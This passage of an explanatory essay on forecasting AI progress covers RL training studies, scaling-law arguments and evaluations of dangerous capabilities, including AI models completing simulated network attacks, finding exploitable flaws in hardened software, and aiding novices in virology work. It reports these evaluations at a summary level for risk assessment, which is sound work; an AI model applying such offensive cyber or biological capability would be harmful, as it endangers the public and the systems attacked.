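NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) gives an example of such a practice set. Researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 136,000 problems. Logic puzzles made up 27% of them, surely far more than their share of ordinary text, and the rest covered mathematics, programming, science and following instructions. Average accuracy on a single attempt improved by 54.8% on the puzzles, compared with 14.7% on mathematics and 13.9% on programming. The puzzles, which improved most, were presumably also the rarest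 kind of problem in ordinary text. But the training and test puzzles came from the same collection, so the result shows the effect of practising a particular kind of puzzle rather than a general gain in logic.

### How much a pass or a fail can teach

Pretraining still matters, because RL can only reinforce what the model sometimes does. If a model succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts at a problem, the result of one attempt carries on average at most

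H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

| Success rate | Most information per attempt | Chance that eight attempts include both a pass and a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 99% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 57% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 0.8% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, a pass gives about 10 bits of information, but only about one attempt in a thousand passes, and each fail gives almost none. The formula is symmetrical, so a problem that the model nearly always solves is just as uninformative.

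The last column matters because of GRPO, a widely used RL method. It takes a group of attempts at the same problem and weights each one by its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in eight passes, it gets a weight of about +2.6 and the others get about −0.4 each. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. NVIDIA's researchers dropped problems that the model always failed or always solved.

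This makes RL a poor way to teach isolated facts. A sentence of training text can supply all 7.6 bits of a birthplace in the invented biographies, while a model guessing among the 200 places would be right about once in 200 attempts. An attempt at a reasoning problem may be thousands of tokens long, and a single pass or fail doesn't identify which step went wrong.

Developers can partly get around this limit. They can use a graded score, which carries more information than a pass or fail. For programming problems, NVIDIA's researchers scored the fraction of tests passed. Developers can also start with easier problems, or train the model on worked solutions until it succeeds often enough to switch to RL.

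### Does RL teach or only select?

If RL works by reinforcing what a model already does occasionally, it may not teach the model anything new. To test this, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For a problem with success rate *p*,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model, meaning the model before RL, solves one problem 30% of the time and a second problem 2% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Average pass@1 has risen from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

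In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that RL-trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

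Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores on mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models could solve. On one set of school problems, 24 of the 25 that the base model solved had at least one sound solution. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because code has to pass a series of tests. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's written solutions, did raise pass@k at every *k* they tested. That makes sense if information is the constraint, because the model can learn from every token of a written solution.

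Two 2026 studies found similar results. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, a small model trained with RL solved 29 school mathematics problems it had previously got wrong, but the base model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* reports that RL raised a 14-billion-parameter model's single-attempt success rate (pass@1) by 2.1 points but lowered the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts (pass@64) from 66.7% to 63.3%. That drop is weak evidence of a loss, because the percentages match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the difference may be a single problem.

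Even if RL only selects among answers the base model could already produce, it can give the model a new competence. Someone with a broken boiler can't use one correct diagnosis among 255 wrong ones if they can't tell which is correct. A model whose accuracy rises from 2% to 90% has become useful, whether or not the knowledge was already there. Whether RL only selects matters more for estimating how much it can improve a model before further gains require a better base model.

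### How practice can erode rare skills

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that pass@k falls at large *k* because most RL training goes to problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is probably already close to 100%. More training on the problem can't raise pass@256 much, but it makes the model favor its preferred solutions even more, which can make it less likely to find unusual solutions to other problems.

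Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through a set of about 7,500 mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. In another version, the model learned only from problems it had failed on all eight attempts. This was possible because the training method, unlike GRPO, makes failed attempts less probable even when all eight fail, which leaves more probability for other approaches. On difficult tests, this version's pass@256 was higher than the base model's.

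Chen and colleagues also followed problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. During ordinary RL, the model began to solve some of these, but it stopped solving a larger number of problems that it could solve before. They conclude that RL adds new abilities and that the losses hide them. This is plausible, but 256 failures don't prove that the base model couldn't solve a problem. A model with a 1 in 500 chance of success on each attempt would fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time.

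The proposed training method also provides stronger evidence that developers can avoid the losses than that RL can extend the range of problems a model can solve. On three tests, it matched the base model's pass@256 or beat it by at most 0.4 points. It gained 10 points on the fourth, but that test is a competition with 30 problems, so the gain amounts to three problems.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also finds that the problems most at risk are those a base model solves only with repeated sampling. Its remedy is to keep the model close to its original behaviour on those problems. RL can therefore make a skill common through practice, but it can also weaken a skill that the model uses too rarely for it to appear in a few attempts.

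### Building new skills from old ones

The best evidence that RL can teach comes from composite skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to apply 25 text operations, each with a meaningless name. For example, removing the vowels and then doubling every letter turns "canary" into "ccnnrryy". The model first learned each operation separately. The researchers then trained copies of it in different ways and tested them on combinations of operations left out of this second stage.

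| Second stage of training | Accuracy on two operations | Accuracy on three operations |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single operations | below 25% | near zero |
| Imitating its own correct solutions to two-operation problems | 15% | below 3% |
| RL on two-operation problems | 64% | 27% |

The model trained with RL on pairs also reached about 15% on four operations. Its lead over the first-stage model grew with more attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. On problems with five operations, the lead was 4 points with one attempt and about 25 points with 1,024. On the easiest problems, the lead shrank with more attempts, as in the earlier work. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the standard tests failed to show this kind of learning because base models could already solve most of the problems.

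RL may instead have restored a general ability to follow nested instructions that the model had before the experiment. The first stage trained the model only on single operations, so it may have taught the model to stop after one. Before RL on pairs, more than half of the model's errors on three-operation problems came from ignoring the combination entirely, for example by analysing only one operation. These errors disappeared after RL.

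*Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL couldn't teach composition from scratch. The tasks were chains of calculations in which each part depends on the previous answer. RL improved accuracy on chains of three to five parts if the model had already seen worked examples with two, but didn't help at all if it had seen only single calculations. The paper acknowledges the tension with Yuan and colleagues' results. The information limit may explain part of it, because RL practice here started with chains of at least three parts, rather than two as in Yuan and colleagues' study. A model that had never seen a chain would rarely have succeeded on ones that long.

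Results on more ordinary mathematics also suggest that models need to practise combining skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on separate mathematical skills produced strong gains on each, but the models usually failed when a problem required two of them together. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. After RL on these pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.7% on chains of three problems, compared with 46.4% after RL on the original problems. Models with 4, 14 and 30 billion parameters also gained. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practising combinations can also improve the separate skills, but that practising only the separate skills may not be enough for a model to combine them.

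The structure of a combination of skills also affects when models learn it. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Models mastered expressions that split the work evenly, such as (a + b) × (c + d), before deeply nested ones, such as a − (b × (c − d)), and they remained unreliable on those with the nesting on the right. Counting the parts of a skill therefore isn't enough to predict when a model will learn it.

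### When RL adds something new

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial reasoning tasks to control what pretraining covered. RL raised pass@128 above the base model's only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. This would explain why Yue and colleagues found that RL did not expand what models could solve in standard mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily.

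*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started directly from a pretraining checkpoint. When the model had first trained on written solutions to the same questions, RL mostly improved pass@1. This difference in starting point can't fully explain the earlier results, since Yue and colleagues also started their main mathematics runs from base models. Testing with 32 attempts is also weaker than testing with 256, because the curves sometimes cross only at larger *k*.

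Teaching and selecting may also be harder to separate than the dispute implies. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts, so no realistic pass@k test would detect the ability. If RL on shorter tasks raises its reliability on each step to 90%, it will complete the whole task 12% of the time. The model has then gained an ability that the base model almost never showed, only by becoming more consistent at steps it could already do. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL creates new reasoning in roughly this way, by improving solvable sub-tasks.

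RL has little to reinforce if the model lacks a component skill entirely. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) therefore describes mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL, as a chance to teach the missing skills, which RL can later combine and strengthen. For forecasters, this means a model may gain a composite skill quickly once it has all the component skills, even if earlier RL on the same task achieved nothing.

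These experiments all used fairly small models, with at most 32 billion parameters. Developers of the largest models rarely release the base version, so outsiders can't make the same comparison on those models.

### Tasks without a checker

A program can check whether code passes its tests, but not whether the code will be easy to maintain or whether an essay is persuasive. RL on checkable tasks will help with such work only if the skills carry over.

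Yuan and colleagues found some transfer between two very different tasks. They took a model that had learned the basics of both Countdown and the text operations, and trained it with RL only on the text operations. Its accuracy on Countdown problems with three numbers rose from 17% to 35%. A model that had the same RL but hadn't learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. So a general skill at combining steps can transfer to another task, but the model has to learn the basics of that task separately. Countdown also has a clear right answer, so the result doesn't show that this skill helps with tasks that lack one.

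Other results are less encouraging. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, RL on mathematics left performance on other subjects essentially unchanged. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* attributes most of the improvement in mathematics from a short period of RL to formatting the answer as the checker expects, which would not help a model write an essay. It found a modest gain in reasoning after longer training.

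Developers can instead try to score tasks that have no checker. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) rewards reasoning that makes the words of a reference answer more probable. This gives a graded score on any subject with good written answers, and it kept the model's reasoning varied and fairly long during training. But the score depends on the reference, so a good answer that takes a different approach may get little credit. Until such methods are proven, RL will probably favour skills with fast and reliable checkers, such as proving theorems or finding flaws in software, over skills such as laboratory work, where an attempt can take days.

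### Learning on the job

Some fine-grained knowledge isn't found in text or practice problems. A building's caretaker may know that the boiler gauge reads too high in cold weather and that one tenant never answers the phone. People learn hundreds of such details in their first months in a job. A language model's weights usually stay fixed after training. One argument for slower progress is therefore that models will remain poor substitutes for experienced workers until they can keep learning after deployment.

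RL would be a slow way to fix this. NVIDIA's researchers trained on 256 problems at a time with 16 attempts at each, or 4,096 attempts per round. A worker who completes 20 jobs a day would need about 205 working days to make that many attempts. If the only feedback were whether each job succeeded, a day's work would supply at most 20 bits of information. People learn faster partly because colleagues explain what went wrong.

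Continued training could also damage what the model already knows. Chen and colleagues' model lost the ability to solve more problems than it learned to solve, and the losses were in mathematics, the subject it was practising. The unchanged scores in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, however, show that RL on one subject needn't harm others. Both results come from training on large sets of problems, so they are only indirect evidence about a model that learns from one workplace.

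But a model may not need to change its weights. It can keep notes and read them before each job. Models can use facts in the prompt that they never learned in training, as the filtered biology models did, so notes should work well for the boiler gauge, which takes one sentence to explain. They should work less well for distinctions that people can't put into words, such as the sound of a pump that is about to fail.

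## How much ability does a small fall in loss buy?

To get from a scaling law to a date, a forecaster has to know which abilities come with a given fall in loss.

### The last bits

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that small falls in loss are worth the most late in training. Writing shortly after OpenAI announced GPT-3, he described how a model might improve as its loss, measured in bits per character, falls.

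| Loss | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 bits | Nothing |
| About 5 bits | How common each letter is, and how often spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 bits | Spelling, punctuation and plurals |
| Below 3 bits | Which words tend to occur together |
| About 2 bits | How to write sentences that begin to make sense |
| 1 to 2 bits | How to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 bits | How to predict text as well as a person |

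The figures are illustrative, not measurements of a single training run. If they are roughly right, loss has already fallen more than four fifths of the way from 8 bits to 0.7 by the time the model's sentences begin to make sense.

Mistakes that any reader would notice may hardly affect the loss. In one of Gwern's examples, a model has to choose between "he" and "she" in a sentence about a woman eating ice cream. Guessing at random adds one bit to the loss, or about 0.014 bits per character over the whole sentence. Describing someone as alive and then, ten sentences later, as dead adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. Gwern reasoned that, since models learn grammar and common facts early, the last differences between them and people must include logic, common sense and an understanding of other people's motives. He compared this to human lives, in which nearly everyone handles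 everyday actions well but a single bad decision can put someone in prison.

The quantization model lets us quantify this argument. In the earlier example, going from 1,000 quanta to 10,000 cut the share of predictions that need a missing skill from about 8% to 4%. Going on to 100,000 quanta adds ten times as many skills but lowers that share by only about 2 more percentage points. The same small fall in loss therefore comes with about 22 times as many new skills as before. But each new skill is also about 22 times rarer, so the value of that fall depends on whether anyone needs those skills.

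### Understanding or trivia?

The new skills could be ways of reasoning or obscure facts, such as the birthplaces of minor footballers. Gwern raised this doubt, noting that a model might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. A model can lose 10 bits on an obscure surname, ten times as much as on a random guess between "he" and "she", so predicting one surname correctly may lower the loss more than predicting one pronoun correctly. But a general way of reasoning helps with many different texts, so a network should learn it before the rarest facts unless it is very hard to learn. Some of the remaining loss may also be noise that a fitted scaling law wrongly includes in the learnable part.

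The comparison with people also supports this reply. Gwern's figure of 0.7 bits per character is near the bottom of the 0.6 to 1.3 range he quotes from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who based it on experiments in which people guessed the next character. GPT-3's loss was about 1.73 nats per token, which at roughly four characters per token is about 0.62 bits per character, already below 0.7. The comparison is rough because the texts were different, but people are probably worse than even fairly small language models at guessing the next token. Yet GPT-3 still made reasoning errors that few adults would make. It could presumably offset the effect of these errors on its loss by remembering names, stock phrases and formatting better than any person does, so matching people's average loss is poor evidence that a model matches their abilities.

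Another of Gwern's figures needs correcting. He wrote that GPT-3 had roughly halved GPT-2's loss, but he seems to have compared bits with nats. In nats, the loss fell from about 2.3 to 1.73, or by a quarter. The correction helps his case, because it means a smaller fall than he thought brought the new abilities that impressed him.

The last-bits argument makes a convincing case that a model that predicted every text as well as possible would need every skill that helps with prediction. But the next fall in loss of a hundredth of a bit won't necessarily bring any particular skill.

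In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) make a related criticism. They separate a weak hypothesis, that loss falls as a power law with more computing, from a strong one, that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. A flattening curve would be enough to refute the weak hypothesis, but they find it uninteresting on its own. The strong one can't be refuted in its current form because it doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when. If a model still can't reason, a defender can always say that its loss isn't low enough yet. They also doubt that existing tests measure an AI system's cognitive abilities well enough to settle the matter.

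This is a fair criticism of Gwern's essay. He asked what larger models would learn, and said he didn't know and knew of nobody who did. But a proponent could fix this by naming a test and a loss threshold in advance, which Du and colleagues' results make possible for some benchmarks.

Forecasters can also predict benchmark scores directly from training compute, without using loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple power law links the training budget to the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks, as long as the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed. Epoch AI's earlier *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* found that overall scores were moderately predictable from compute and that scores on individual tasks were less so. Such predictions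 are useful tests because they can turn out to be wrong, but they require a benchmark on which models already show some progress.

### Progress that most users don't notice

In his 2026 essay on the quanta hypothesis, Michaud uses the long list of skills to explain why progress can look stalled to most users while specialists see large gains. Most people's requests mainly need common skills, which models learned long ago. The skills they are learning now are further down the list, and each matters to only a few people.

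Suppose each of a typical user's requests needs one skill, and the skills come up in the same proportions as in the training text. When the model goes from 10,000 quanta to 100,000, its failures fall from about 4 requests in 100 to 2, which the user may not notice. A vet who treats cage birds may mostly need skills that are among the 90,000 newly learned quanta, in which case the model goes from nearly useless to reliable for her.

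The plateau should be less visible to people who give the model long jobs. Errors compound, so on a job that needs 20 such skills, the same improvement raises the success rate from about 48% to 72%. Someone who asks short questions and someone who delegates a day's work could therefore disagree about whether a new model is better, and each could be right about their own tasks.

A developer whose models really had stalled could use the same explanation as an excuse. To tell the two cases apart, specialists would have to write their tests before the new model comes out.

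### Skills that a model never learns

Michaud also sketches a proof that a model could miss a fixed share of skills without any visible break in its loss curve. The quantization model shows how this can happen. Suppose that a network can never learn a fraction *f* of the skills, spread evenly down the list, but learns the others in order of frequency. Let t(m) be the share of predictions that need a skill beyond the *m*-th. When the network has worked its way down to that point, the share of predictions that need a skill it lacks is

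f + (1 − f) × t(m)

The second term still falls as m^−α, just as it would if the network could learn everything. The first term never changes, so anyone who fits a scaling law will count it as part of the loss floor, along with the real unpredictability of text.

Users would soon notice if a network lacked common skills. But suppose it lacks only a tenth of the skills rarer than the thousandth most common. The missing skills matter for only about 0.8% of predictions. If lacking one adds 3 nats to the loss each time, the floor rises by about 0.024 nats. That would be easy to miss, because even estimates of Chinchilla's floor from the same data differ by 0.13 nats: Hoffmann and colleagues estimated 1.69, and Epoch AI's refit gave 1.82.

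The result shows that a smooth loss curve can't rule out such gaps, but not that real models have them. They could plausibly occur in composite skills whose parts give no learning signal, like the staircase lamps with many switches.

### From rarity to years

For a concept that is merely rare, the quantization model allows a rough calculation of the wait, because a concept that is ten times rarer needs ten times as much text. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the computing used to train leading language models was growing about 5 times a year. If data grows as the square root of computing, it grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.24, each year. The wait is then

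ln 10 / ln 2.24 ≈ 2.9 years

A concept a hundred times rarer would take about 5.7 years. These estimates assume that data grows as the square root of computing, which approximates the best split of computing between parameters and data. With the original Chinchilla exponents, data should grow slightly faster, as computing to the power of 0.55, and the wait for a concept ten times rarer falls from about 2.9 years to 2.6.

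Several of the assumptions behind this calculation no longer hold.

| Assumption | Does it still hold? | Effect on the wait if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| All the extra computing goes to pretraining | No, developers also spend it on RL and on thinking at the time of use | Longer |
| Developers can keep finding fresh human text | Not for much longer at this rate | Longer, or endless |
| New text mentions the concept as often as old text did | No, developers select text and generate more of it | Shorter for subjects they choose, longer for others |
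| The number of examples needed stays the same | Probably not, since larger networks seem to need fewer | Shorter |
| The concept is rare, not composite | Only for some concepts | Unpredictable |

The firmest limit is the amount of text available. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had published roughly 300 trillion tokens of usable text. A developer already training on 30 trillion tokens could therefore increase its data tenfold only once, over those same 2.9 years, before running out of new text. Training on the same text again can help, but it doesn't add facts that nobody has written down.

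The other failures can change the answer just as much. If pretraining compute only doubled each year, the wait would be 6.6 years. If instead every tenfold increase in parameters halved the number of examples needed, and parameters grew by a factor of √5 a year, the wait would be about 2.2 years.

The 2.9-year figure is therefore most useful as a default for obscure knowledge that no developer is trying to teach. Forecasters who apply it to a skill that developers are training with extra text or RL will probably predict too long a wait.

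### Telling a model from a person

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023), published by Epoch AI, converts a model's loss into the amount of text a judge would have to read to tell the model from a human. This method, called the Direct Approach, doesn't require a list of skills.

The judge starts at even odds and updates them with each token. If the scaling law's floor is the true unpredictability of human text, the reducible loss equals the average evidence that each token provides, in nats. To reach odds of 99 to 1, the judge needs ln 99, or about 4.6 nats, of evidence. With a reducible loss of 0.01 nats per token,

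tokens needed ≈ 4.6 / 0.01 = 460

As *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* puts it, halving the reducible loss doubles the time that the judge needs.

This judge knows the exact probability of every token under both hypotheses. A human judge misses most of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the length by a "slowdown factor". Epoch AI's median guess for this factor was 53, which turns 460 tokens into about 24,000. The team estimates that a typical scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens. If a trained judge couldn't reliably identify a model over that length, then on this reasoning the model could do the intellectual work behind a paper.

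Barnett and Besiroglu proposed this as an upper bound on the computing needed. A good enough judge could use any defect to identify a model, so a model that nobody can identify must be competent. But a competent model may still be identifiable. For example, a program can play Go better than any person in a style that experts recognise at once. In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), Sempere likewise calls indistinguishability a sufficient but not necessary sign of ability. Developers may also find ways to automate a task that need less computing than imitating people perfectly.

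Barnett announced the method in *A proposed method for forecasting TAI*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. He suggested 10^40 arithmetic operations as a reasonable hard upper bound with 2022 algorithms, and gave a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35. He also wrote that the framework would most likely prove useless for forecasting.

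Even the bound may not hold, because a model could pass as human over the length of a paper without having the rare skill that a particular discovery needs. If a distinction saves 1 bit on one token in ten thousand, a perfect judge would need about 66,000 tokens, or 12 papers, to notice that a model lacked it. The kind of text also matters. A reader of Barnett's announcement asked whether training on more text that has little to do with science could keep lowering the average loss without improving scientific ability.

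The network that never learns a tenth of the rarer skills stays about 0.024 nats above the true floor however much compute is used to train it, so a perfect judge could identify it after about 190 tokens. The Direct Approach would count that gap as part of the floor and wrongly predict that the judge would need ever more text as training compute grew.

The result is also extremely sensitive to two guesses, the length of text required and the slowdown factor, both of which came from internal polls at Epoch AI. With the original Chinchilla exponents, making the text ten times longer takes about 3 million times as much computing. The 80% range for the length was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and the middle 70% of the slowdown distribution ran from about 10 to 290. If the two guesses are independent, they alone give an 80% range of about 18 orders of magnitude for the computing needed. Barnett and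 Besiroglu had criticised an earlier forecasting model, based on comparisons with biological systems such as the brain, for spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude.

They hoped to narrow the range by experiment, for example by revealing text to volunteers one word at a time until the volunteers were 90% sure whether a person had written it. *Now THIS is forecasting*, an explanation of the method by the research organisation Convergence Analysis, points out that the method also relies on scaling laws far beyond the range in which anyone has measured them, and that correcting the Chinchilla fit brings the predicted dates forward. With the refitted exponents, text ten times longer takes a few hundred thousand times as much computing, instead of 3 million times as much.

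Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combined the bound with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms. Its default settings gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, with a median of 2029, though Epoch AI said that these weren't its researchers' overall views. In July 2023, the team began lowering the computing requirement, for example from 10^32 operations to 10^30, because it was an upper bound. The size of that reduction was another judgement rather than a result of the theory. The team later changed its assumptions about investment and algorithmic progress, and in March 2024 it disabled the interactive version but left the code available. Epoch AI's later economic model, *GATE* (2025), relates the stock of computing, adjusted for better algorithms, to the labour tasks that AI can automate.

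## Which dangerous and useful competences have arrived fast, and which slowly?

A forecast based on average loss can't show which jobs AI systems will learn first, and progress so far has been very uneven. In little more than a year, language models went from failing almost all the problems in the hardest part of a mathematics test to solving almost all of them. They also became able to carry out a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. Even earlier, they had outscored most virologists on written questions, yet in the largest public trial, access to mid-2025 models didn't clearly help beginners complete laboratory work.

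### Attacking computer networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. Its tests include capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), no model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at that level 73% of the time.

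A real attack requires many such skills in sequence, so AISI also built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimates a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

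A small gain in reliability could explain the rise from three completions to six. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need 96.3% reliability on each step to finish three times in ten, and 98.4% to finish six times in ten. With only ten attempts, the difference could also be luck. The average number of steps completed is a better measure of gradual progress, and it had reached 16 before any model finished all 32.

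AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimates the pace from a larger set of separate tasks. It measures the length of task, in experts' working time, that a model completes with an 80% success rate. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

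The 4.7-month figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. It is much less clear how far the two newest models are above the trend, because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and these models solved nearly all of them. AISI says it can't yet tell whether the two models represent a one-off jump or a new, faster trend.

These results also come from easy targets. The simulated networks had no defenders, and the tests didn't penalize the models for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview can attack well-defended systems.

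OpenAI later reported success against harder targets. Its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding which safeguards a model needs, has a High and a Critical threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. In August, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had met the Critical threshold.

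A model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. As evidence, OpenAI reported that Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

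The seven months between High and Critical are at best a rough guide to the speed of progress. As a precaution, a developer can treat a model as High before having firm evidence, whereas OpenAI had demonstrations for Astra. OpenAI also set the thresholds and judged its own model. Still, an attack on a hardened browser is direct evidence of an ability that AISI could not test on undefended networks.

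### Problems with definite answers

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, the released version of OpenAI's model, scored 97.6%, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

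The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a correction for errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. But the errors can't account for much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% would correspond to less than 9% on the rest.

The test covers only part of what mathematicians do. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check, so a high score is little evidence that a model can choose a question worth asking.

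### Virology on paper

The Virology Capabilities Test, introduced in 2025, covers practical laboratory knowledge, such as how to work out why an experiment failed. METR (2026), a research non-profit that measures AI capabilities, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In August 2025, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reported that all the models tested scored above the human average of 40% on 350 held-out troubleshooting questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and that o3 still scored highest.

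More recent scores are hard to compare with these. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places a model called Beam among the best on the Virology Capabilities Test, but only on the 107 questions, out of 279, that don't need images. So we know that models passed most experts early on, but not how quickly they have improved since.

Models also help beginners with written work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with access to models did better than both novices with only the internet and experts.

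### Beginners in the laboratory

Beginners did not clearly gain the same advantage when they had to do the work by hand. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models of the time, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together simulate producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

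The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) did. On growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further through the procedures, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored.

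With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models on such tasks, but weak evidence against a modest one.

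Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of people without models and 27% of people with them would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both how easy the work was and how much the models would help.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find where people with models had failed. It looked at one core task, in which participants had to choose materials and a method before doing the physical work. Of the 56 people the original analysis had counted as requesting the right materials, only 12 completed the task. Many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those, so at least some of what had looked like a failure of manual skill was a failure to choose the right materials.

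| Stage of the task | People with models |
|---|---|
| Started in the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

So up to 41% of the people who could have succeeded at the physical stage did so, rather than 21%. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models had often given wrong advice on this choice, but that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

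The others might not have reached 41% even with better advice, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful with their hands. Estimating how much the models' benefit would have grown with better advice would also require knowing how often people without models went wrong at the same point. But the recount shows that the original figures counted failures that began with a wrong choice as failures of the physical work.

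There seems to be no published trial of similar size with 2026 models. AISI found that non-experts using models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet, according to *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, from the AI news site Transformer. Writing a feasible plan is an earlier stage than finishing an experiment, so this doesn't contradict the trial. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold benefit.

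### Designing and interpreting experiments

Models also have trouble with scientific tasks that involve no physical lab work. *LABBench2* (2026), a revised benchmark for biology research, uses open questions instead of multiple choice and includes tasks that require finding information in files. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the earlier version, depending on the model, so the older scores were partly due to an easier question format.

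*TwinLab-Bench* (2026) has models design their own experiments in simulations of real laboratories, where most results come from real laboratory data. As of November 2026, the strongest model averaged less than 50 out of 100. The most common experimental error by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was accepting an explanation without running a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives.

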